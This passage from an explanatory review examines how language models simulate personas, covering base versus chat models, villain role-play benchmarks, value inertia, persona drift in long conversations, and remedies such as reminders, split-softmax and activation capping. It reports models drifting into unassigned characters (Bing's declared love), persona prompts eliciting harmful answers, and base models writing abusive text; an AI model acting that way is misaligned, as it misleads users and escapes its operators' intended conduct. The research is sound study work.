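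Both Qwen2.5 chat models scored slightly higher than their base versions on MAUVE for this corpus too. MultiWOZ users mostly state what they need and ask for a booking, which is close to how an assistant talks. Post-training may therefore do little harm when the simulated person is brisk, cooperative and clear about the task.

### What base models get wrong

A base model's reply can be lifelike in style but make no sense. In one WildChat conversation, the user asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT-4, got an evasive answer, and then asked what version it was. In the user's role, the Mistral base model instead wrote, "How can we make you the me?" Its chat version asked what the chatbot could do, which is bland but intelligible. Average scores over thousands of replies can hide such failures, because a few nonsensical sentences hardly change the overall distribution.

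The method also removed some typical failures before scoring. When a base model continued past its own turn and began writing the other speaker's, the program kept only the first turn. It also discarded empty replies. These repairs are sensible, and a museum or a survey team would make them too, but with them, the scores measure a base model with some supporting software.

More importantly, the base models never had to keep a conversation going. They wrote each reply from the real conversation up to that point, in which people had already stayed on the subject and remembered the goal. Kang and colleagues warn that base models sometimes drift out of the conversation and lose track of a person's long-term intentions. Their experiments don't measure how quickly this happens when the model builds on its own earlier replies. The low scores on DialOp, where people must balance a budget, a family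 and a list of sights, suggest that base models struggle with goals even one reply at a time.

Size and training data matter as well. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 0.97 on Reddit but 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat. Several of the corpora were public before the newer models were trained, so these models may have assigned some human replies a high probability because they had seen them in training. Web text also has a different mix of speakers from any particular country, so a base model could represent people who post online much better than those who don't.

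Base models are also more likely than post-trained models to write abusive or dangerous text. Someone testing moderation rules may want simulated users to insult each other, since real users do, but a museum would not want this from Edith. Kang and colleagues suggest applying the same protections used for human posts, or having a chat model filter the output.

### Letting a chat model choose

Tandem models combine the two kinds. The base model samples N candidate replies to the context c, and the chat model picks the one it scores highest:

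û = argmax s(u, c), for u among the N candidates

The chat model picks from a set of candidate replies and has to return its choice word for word, because otherwise it would rewrite the reply in its own style. In one version, it first writes a plan of what the speaker believes, wants and intends. In another, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes.

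Selecting among several candidates can remove most of a base model's nonsense. If one candidate in five is unusable and the program samples four, all four are unusable only 0.16% of the time. But selection can also filter out kinds of people who really exist. If 30% of users would reply rudely and the chat model picks a polite candidate whenever there is one, only 0.8% of the selected replies are rude. A tandem model keeps the base model's wording, but which speakers appear depends on the chat model's selection.

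On MultiWOZ, the tandem model's dialogue labels were closer to people's than any single model's were, with a distance of 0.088 for single turns and 0.280 for sequences of three. The tandem model also clearly improved the MAUVE score on MultiWOZ but made little difference on the other datasets. Replacing the Mistral base model with a Qwen3 base model cut the MultiWOZ score from 0.87 to 0.40, while the Qwen3 base model alone scored 0.71. Base models alone were more diverse than tandem models, so Kang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity. On Reddit, the tandem model's Vendi diversity score of 5.4 was closer to that of Mistral's chat version than to the base model's 6.2, although its replies overlapped little in wording.

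In a control, a Qwen3 chat model wrote the candidate replies as well as choosing among them, and MAUVE was 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on MultiWOZ. This helps show where the benefit comes from, since careful selection can't restore kinds of reply that the model writing the candidates hardly ever produces.

### Playing villains

An earlier paper listed five problems with simulated people: diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalisation. Kang and colleagues argue that the first four result from post-training and that base models don't share them, though they mainly measured diversity and resemblance to human text. Other failures may occur because the training text contains too little of what the role needs, or because the prompt doesn't specify it.

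Villains look like an obvious casualty of post-training, since developers train chat models to be honest and kind. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It has 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Chat models read a character's profile and a scene and continued it, with an instruction to act as an expert actor. A judge model marked every inconsistency with the profile from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

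S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of those marks, Dₘ is the highest single mark and T is the number of turns the character speaks.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not outright malicious. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of hints and smiles. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, had the queen insult the king and the king threaten her. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with open aggression in this way.

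The average gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains amounts to little more than one extra inconsistency of the mildest kind. Four fewer turns with the same number of errors would have nearly the same effect, so differences in how much the characters speak could also contribute to the gap.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because the penalties were highest for traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. But loyalty, which nobody trains models against, was penalised as heavily. The average penalty was 3.43 for loyal paragons and 3.74 for loyal villains, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. The ranking of models also only partly fits the explanation. Claude models played villains poorly relative to their general ability, as expected if safety training is the cause, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max did worse.

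The study tested no base models, so it can't separate the effect of safety training from other causes. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the larger collection from which the benchmark was drawn, and if fiction in general has so few, models have had fewer examples to learn from. A manipulator also needs a secret aim, and a profile that calls her manipulative doesn't supply one. The model has to invent the scheme as it goes, as it does with the animal in twenty questions. Reasoning did not solve this by itself. In the seven models that had both modes, villain scores were 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

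Post-training probably still contributes. Base versions of Olmo 3 readily described an evil Alex, and Reusens and colleagues found that chat models also had trouble staying antagonistic or careless. The decisive experiment would give the same scenes to matched base and chat models, with prompts suited to each.

### Knowing too much

A convincing character must also lack knowledge that the character wouldn't have. The preschooler character that couldn't find the square root of 27 did give the square root of 25, which few children of that age could. In the attribution graph, the child features weren't enough to produce "I don't know" without a feature for hard problems. That feature was active for 27 but not for 25. When the researchers activated it artificially for 25, "I don't know" became more probable. The character's ignorance thus depended partly on how hard the problem was in general,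 rather than on what a preschooler learns.

Kang and colleagues expect this problem in base models as well, because these models are also trained on encyclopedias and books. They report that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, including wrong methods, but usually less often than people make them. This is a drawback for anyone who wants simulated pupils, because a teacher learns little from a pupil who only says "I don't know" and needs one who, for example, adds the denominators of two fractions because he thinks that is the correct method.

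Missing data is the most plausible cause. People write mostly about what they know, and somebody who has never heard of compound interest doesn't post about not having heard of it. Post-training probably makes the problem worse by rewarding correct answers, but a base model would have it too. A prompt can help a little by listing what the character doesn't know, though nobody could list everything.

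Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model in which the chat model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact. If 30% of school leavers would know it, a reply that uses the fact is accepted 30% of the time. Otherwise the base model writes another reply, with an instruction not to use that fact. They describe this as work in progress and give no results. The model making the estimate would have to know the fact itself, and people are known to be bad at guessing what others don't know.

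### Values that stay the same in every role

If a chat model's default character shows through a role, its moral views should change little from one role to the next. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) tested this in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* with seven chat models, now old, from the Claude 3, GPT and Llama 3 families. For each questionnaire, they used 200 random personas, each a short list of facts such as age, sex, religion, income, job and country. The models rated statements on a six-point scale as each persona.

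The researchers used an inertia index to measure how little the answers varied. The index is 1 minus the normalised entropy that Reusens and colleagues used, so it is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and about 0.61 if the answers divide evenly between two of the six points on the scale. On a questionnaire about moral judgements, the index was 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for avoiding harm, but between 0.17 and 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity. About nine in ten answers on fairness and harm fell on two points of the scale.

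Some individual facts about a persona had a large effect. In three models' answers to a second questionnaire, on personal values, the average score for tradition rose from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare, and sex had almost no effect on any value. The models therefore used the persona for some values and not for others, though Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional Orthodox believer may just be a stereotype.

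They also drew three separate sets of 200 personas, found correlations above 0.99 between the models' average answers, and took this as a sign that the bias lies in the model. But averages over large random groups would agree even if each persona changed the answers greatly, just as two large polls of the same country give similar results even when voters disagree. The spread of answers within one set is better evidence.

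The index has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether that spread is too narrow. Most people of any religion or income agree that it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, so strong agreement on harm may be realistic. The models would then be wrong only if they left out the minority who disagree.

The prompts may also be part of the cause. One persona was a Muslim farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest possible income and no schooling beyond early childhood. Such a man may not exist, and his age and income would reveal little about his views on fairness, so the model has to fill in the rest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that longer life stories might have a stronger effect. They suggest both training data and post-training as sources of the default, but the two are hard to separate because the comparison includes no base models.

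### Traits that depend on the task

A model can also play a role more consistently in some tasks than in others. Reusens and colleagues found that their personas were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, and less so when the model answered open questions such as what music it liked. In conversation, the assigned traits were not statistically significantly more consistent than traits the prompt had not mentioned. A second turn helped slightly because it gave the model more room to show the character.

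Most of this probably comes from the task rather than from post-training. A socialist asked about music has little reason to mention politics, but the scoring counts his silence as inconsistency. A good survey result may not carry over to conversation, so developers have reason to test a persona on the kind of conversation it will have.

When the prompt didn't specify a trait, the models were cheerful, conscientious, agreeable and open unless the role suggested otherwise. A sad persona was more introverted and less conscientious than a happy one, and in the Qwen2.5 model every occupation was extroverted except the economist. The cheerfulness seems to come from the Assistant persona, and the exception for economists from a stereotype learned in pretraining. Reusens and colleagues recommend comparing base and chat models to find out how much post-training contributes.

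### Asking for an expert

Users often begin a question with "You are an expert in tax law", hoping for a better answer. This makes some sense for a base model, because web text contains many bad answers and the label makes a competent writer more probable. But a chat model's default speaker is already supposed to be competent. In Lu and colleagues' map of roles, analysts, consultants and researchers are close to the Assistant, so asking for one of them is asking for only a small change.

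Anthropic's example fits this expectation. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the correct square root of 27 as a graduate student and with no role, but not in the preschool role. This one easy calculation doesn't show how roles affect answers to difficult questions, where an expert role might lead the model to use a better method or check its work. But no role can supply this year's tax rates if they were missing from the training data, and a simulated tax lawyer may state a wrong figure with more confidence than the Assistant would.

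## How a prompted persona fades over a long conversation

A persona that holds in the first reply may not last the whole conversation. Edith could be blunt with a museum visitor for ten minutes and then start thanking him for his thoughtful questions. When an assigned persona falls back towards the Assistant like this, researchers call it persona drift. They also use the term for the opposite movement, in which the Assistant slides into a character that nobody assigned, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in February 2023 when it told a user that it loved him.

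The museum wants its model to stay out of the Assistant persona, while the developer of a general chatbot wants its model to stay in it. A fix for one kind of drift can therefore make the other worse.

### Assigned personas that wear off

Li, Liu and colleagues measured drift without a judge model in an early experiment, described in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). Two copies of the LLaMA 2 70B chat model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might have to answer everything in French while the other had to be joyful. To check how well the French speaker was following its prompt in round five, for example, the researchers replaced its partner's message in that round with a set question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating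 the probability that it was in French.

Across 200 conversations, the average score fell noticeably within eight rounds. The models also began to follow their partner's system prompt, which they had never seen, so a model doesn't always return to the Assistant's habits as its own prompt's influence fades. The scoring is hard to dispute, but only some of the 100 test prompts describe a character, while the others set a language, an answer format or facts to remember.

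Personas still fade in much newer models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated the latest passage for 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations without a countermeasure, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

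This result depends on the ratings of the judges, which are four language models. They didn't see the persona prompt and they agreed closely with each other, but they can all agree on a reading that a clinician would reject. The scores may also fall because the topic changes. If the friends have moved on from lessons to weekend plans by turn 25, the student has fewer occasions to mention lost homework, and her score drops although her character is the same. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because restating the persona slowed the decline.

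A model can also drift from its prompted persona while staying consistent with what it has already said. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a judge model checked each line of a simulated person against the persona prompt and, separately, against the speaker's earlier lines. In open-ended conversations of 10 to 60 turns, 99% of the lines from a small Llama chat model fitted what the speaker had already said, but only 62% fitted the persona. The 62% figure is approximate, because the judge agreed with human raters on about 75% of persona checks for this task.

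### The Assistant in coding, therapy and philosophy

Lu and colleagues used their Assistant Axis to track the default character over a conversation. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. A stronger model played the user, and the tested model had no system prompt. The researchers averaged the tested model's activations over each reply and measured the average's position along the axis.

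In coding and writing conversations, all three models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical ones, they moved much further towards the other end of the axis. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

This experiment measures drift without a judge model, which is an advantage over ratings. But a position on the axis doesn't show which persona has replaced the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues prompted a model to play an angel or a demon, the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn. Across 275 roles, position correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Some of the movement in therapy-like conversations could also reflect the topic, since a model with a stable persona may produce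 different activations when discussing grief than unit tests.

### A question in the middle of a coding session

The stability in coding seems to conflict with *CONTEXTECHO*, in which Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report drift in long coding sessions. They took a real session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points they copied the context, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked it something unrelated to the work, such as its favourite programming language. They then discarded the copy so that the questions never affected the session.

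Each model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap was

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one example, the model chose Python after the real session, but after the filler it said it had no preferences. On five questions about the model as a programmer, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a later extension, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

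This result and the stability that Lu and colleagues found can both be correct. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding messages, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model personal questions. A model may sound like the Assistant while it fixes a bug and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge. In an audit with five judges, the average gap was positive with some and negative with others, and the consensus of two judges was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed better on which models drifted most. Counts of hedging phrases, stated preferences and similar features, which require no judge, also separated the two sets of answers, so the manner of answering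 changed in the main session.

It is less clear whether this change amounts to a different persona. The rubric counts denying preferences as the proper assistant answer, but a developer may have trained a newer assistant to name a favourite language when asked. The models also continued to identify themselves correctly. Most of them were continuing a transcript written by Claude, so they may have picked up Claude's manner rather than lost their own.

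The drift was present at the first measured point of the session and did not grow afterwards, so length alone is a poor guide to how far a model has drifted. Compaction, in which the program replaces older history with a summary, did not remove the drift. Over 169 compactions, the average change in the gap was −0.03.

### When models talk to each other

Human users often bring a conversation back to a practical task, but another model may not. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies where conversations between models end up, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The speakers were either two copies of the same model or two different models. One had to support a proposal and the other to oppose it.

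The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its meaning and style, then compared the final replies. Final replies from copies of the same model fell in a region characteristic of that model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread of its own final replies. The regions also appeared when neither speaker had a side to defend, so the debate roles did not create them.

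When two different models debated, each usually ended closer to the other's region than it would have with a copy of itself. Let s_A and s_B be the final replies of models A and B when each debates a copy of itself, and m_A be A's final reply when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A value of 0 means B did not draw A towards B's region, and a value of 1 means A moved the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's region, so they were not simply blending two styles.

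These positions don't depend on a judge model, but they mix a speaker's manner with the content of the argument. Using a judge model to measure specific traits, Ko and Geiping found that Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself and that its partners began to do the same. They also had the models report their own stance after each turn. Some GPT speakers assigned to oppose a proposal gradually came to support it, while Gemini and Qwen models tended towards neutrality. These changes show an assigned role weakening, but a speaker's self-report may differ from what it argued.

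Ko and Geiping also describe a more extreme case from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In over 90% of conversations where two copies talked freely, they went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols, although nobody had assigned this character to either copy.

### Attention to the opening prompt

One explanation for drift is that the model's attention to its system prompt gradually weakens. A transformer computes each new token using attention heads, each of which takes a weighted combination of information about the earlier tokens. The weights in each head add up to 1. If they were spread evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the weight in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in one of 4,000.

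Li and colleagues found that in one attention head of a smaller LLaMA 2 model, attention to the prompt (π) stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply when the next turn began. Their mathematical explanation, for a simplified transformer, is that the model's own text stays close to the directions already present in the prompt, while the user's text adds new ones. They acknowledge that their measurement shows only a correlation between falling attention and the fading persona.

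Falling attention to the system prompt can't explain the drift away from the Assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, because those models had no system prompt. It also doesn't fit the coding sessions well. Filler and real work took up equal space, so dilution by length should have affected both equally, but the answers differed. Falling attention is a more plausible contributor when a persona depends on a few sentences at the start of the chat.

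### New evidence about the speaker

Another explanation is that the conversation also provides evidence about who is speaking, and this evidence gradually outweighs the prompt. Suppose the museum's prompt makes a blunt Edith 100 times as probable as a polite one, but each exchange is 1.3 times as likely if Edith is polite. After 18 exchanges the polite Edith is more probable, since 1.3¹⁸ is about 112, even though the prompt still favors the blunt one by 100 to 1.

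This would explain why models pick up traits from their partners, and why two copies of the same model can amplify a small tendency by repeating it back to each other more strongly. It doesn't explain where the factor of 1.3 comes from. The martingale argument implies that a model that updates ideally doesn't drift on average as it reads its own text. Edith's replies push her towards politeness only if the model already writes them too politely, or if the visitor's manner suggests that he is talking to someone polite.

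Lu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how the latest message affects the next reply. They converted each user message into a list of numbers and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for writing in a particular voice moved it away.

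The same messages only weakly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² = 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. This counts against the idea that models move steadily away from the Assistant whatever the user says.

This result is weaker evidence about what causes the movement. The simulated user wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so the message may carry information about earlier drift. A prediction based only on the topic would also do fairly well, because philosophical conversations had lower positions than coding ones. Messages could still move the model despite the low figure for change. If each position depended entirely on the current message, the change would depend on both the current and the previous message. When the two messages are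 similar, the change would be small and mostly noise, which the current message can't predict.

A better test would put a coding question at the end of a philosophical conversation and check whether the model returned to the Assistant persona at once. The interruptions by Ding and colleagues are close to this test. The final question was always the same, but the answer depended on the earlier text as well as the latest message.

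### A pull towards the default

A third possible cause is training. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of therapy, which they attribute to post-training that rewards helpful, upbeat answers. The fading ADHD student fits this explanation, since random errors alone would make some students show more symptoms and others fewer, with no strong trend. Models also ended their debates in characteristic regions, which suggests that each model has its own habits and that these become stronger without a human user.

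The most plausible explanation is that training makes the Assistant the default and the conversation moves the model towards or away from it. A pull towards the Assistant can't by itself explain why the model drifts away from it in emotional or philosophical conversations. If the model is playing Edith, a mild visitor and the trained habit would both make her more polite, whereas a user who demands confessions would work against the habit.

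All these experiments used chat models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from weaknesses that base models share. Giving a base model and its chat version the same backstory and the same long conversation would help to separate them. Training towards a default persona would be a likely cause if only the chat version grew cheerful and organised, but an unlikely one if both models lost the persona equally fast.

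### Repeating the persona

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its persona. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder, each kept in the student model's context for only one reply. In some conversations, the reminder came at fixed times, after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, a program checked the symptom score every four turns from turn 8 to turn 24 and added the reminder if the score differed from its turn 4 value by more than about 4 points.

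| Inserted text, after Leins and colleagues | Timing | Average final score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When the score drifted | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | When the score drifted | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about specific behaviours | When the score drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

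Waiting for drift before repeating the persona gave no reliable advantage over repeating it on a fixed schedule, probably because the program could respond only after the persona had already changed. The program that waited also usually repeated the full persona four times, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

Each reminder had a brief effect. When reminders repeated the full persona at fixed times, the score rose by 0.8 on average over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those without one, though the 5.2 drop includes the early decline before the first reminder. Repeating the persona more often seemed to help slightly.

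The 87% figure describes only the decline after turn 8. Over the whole conversation, the typical student still lost 6.9 points, compared with 21.0 without reminders. A separate model wrote the new instructions after seeing which of the 18 symptoms had become too weak or too strong. The judges then scored the student on those same 18 symptoms, so the instructions targeted what was being measured. Testing whether the character improved would require rating aspects of her that the instructions didn't mention. The method also needs four judges and another model running alongside the conversation.

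In the coding sessions, Ding and colleagues inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens to remind the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and show it how to give a one-line answer. Scores rose to nearly the maximum for almost all models. But the reminder included the answer that the rubric rewarded, and a placebo that didn't mention persona worked as well on separate tests of output format. The reminder seems to make models follow instructions more closely in general, whether or not they have drifted.

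### Increasing attention to the prompt

Li and colleagues also tried to counter falling attention directly. Their method, split-softmax, increases the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method needs no training and takes up no context, but it requires access to the network's internal calculations.

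The more strongly split-softmax was applied, the more accuracy the model lost on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Repeating the system prompt reduced accuracy similarly and also used up context. At about the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. The improvement from split-softmax shows that attention to the prompt affects how well a model follows it. It doesn't prove that falling attention caused the original drift, because increasing attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

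### Separate views for two models

Some drift in conversations between models comes simply from how the transcript is labelled. A chat model takes a transcript in which its own turns carry one label and the user's turns another. When two models talk, each therefore needs its own version, with its partner's lines labelled as the user's. If a program gives both models the same version, one of them may receive its own lines under its partner's label and begin to play the wrong part.

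Luo and Laban (2026) fix this in *SPASM* by storing who said each line and relabelling the history for each model as "self" and "partner". They tested the method on conversations between a client with a persona and a responder, using nine pairings of three models. With an ordinary shared transcript, human annotators found that a speaker had taken over its partner's role in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. With the relabelled histories, the annotators found no such cases. A judge model still flagged 3 to 24% of those conversations, so relying on automatic evaluation alone could have been misleading here.

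The effect on ordinary persona drift was much smaller. At intervals, the researchers asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation, and measured the distance between these answers and the ones it gave before the conversation:

drift = 1 − cos(E(answer before), E(answer now))

E converts an answer into a list of numbers, and the drift is 0 if the lists for the two answers point in the same direction. Separate views reduced the drift by only 0.006 to 0.042, and one of the nine reductions could easily be due to chance. The method takes almost no extra work, so it is worth using when simulating conversations between models. It won't help the museum, because its visitors are people and already have their own label.

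### Training for consistency

A more expensive approach is to train the model to stay in character. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. For a persona prompt P and the speaker's T lines r₁ to r_T, the consistency score is

C = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

where J is 1 if the judge considers the line consistent with the prompt and 0 otherwise. After training, the score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for patients in therapy and 20.6% for students with a preferred way of learning. It also stayed high in longer conversations. The paper's summary claims a cut in inconsistency of over 55%, which hides the large differences between tasks.

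These results have the same weakness as those for the coached ADHD student, because the same kind of verdict was both the reward and the main test. A patient who mentioned her anxiety in every line would score perfectly but be tiresome to talk to. Human raters confirmed the improvement, but on only ten dialogues. The judge agreed with people reasonably well on the persona check, 75 to 90% of the time depending on the task, while people agreed with each other a little over 70% of the time.

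Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes. A patient who feels better after good advice counts as inconsistent if her prompt describes her as hopeless. For training therapists, a patient who never improves may be hardly more useful than one who recovers in two turns. A better reward would compare each line with what this patient would say at that point in the conversation, but that would be much harder for a judge to assess.

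### Activation capping

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues propose, keeps the Assistant from drifting without changing the model's weights. It sets a minimum position τ on the Assistant Axis and corrects the activations h only when they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit vector along the axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would add the same multiple of v in both cases.

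Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, with τ set near the Assistant's usual position. The models gave substantially fewer harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to elicit them, and scored about the same on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly because they did well on these tests, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on other tests.

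Capping needs access to the model's activations, so customers who only send text to a company's model can't use it. It may also interfere with legitimate requests. Writing in a distinctive voice moves a model away from the Assistant even when the user only wants a short story, and none of the four tests measured fiction or role-play. If the museum capped its model this way, Edith would probably turn into the Assistant sooner. To keep her blunt, the museum would have to set the minimum along a direction computed from her own replies.
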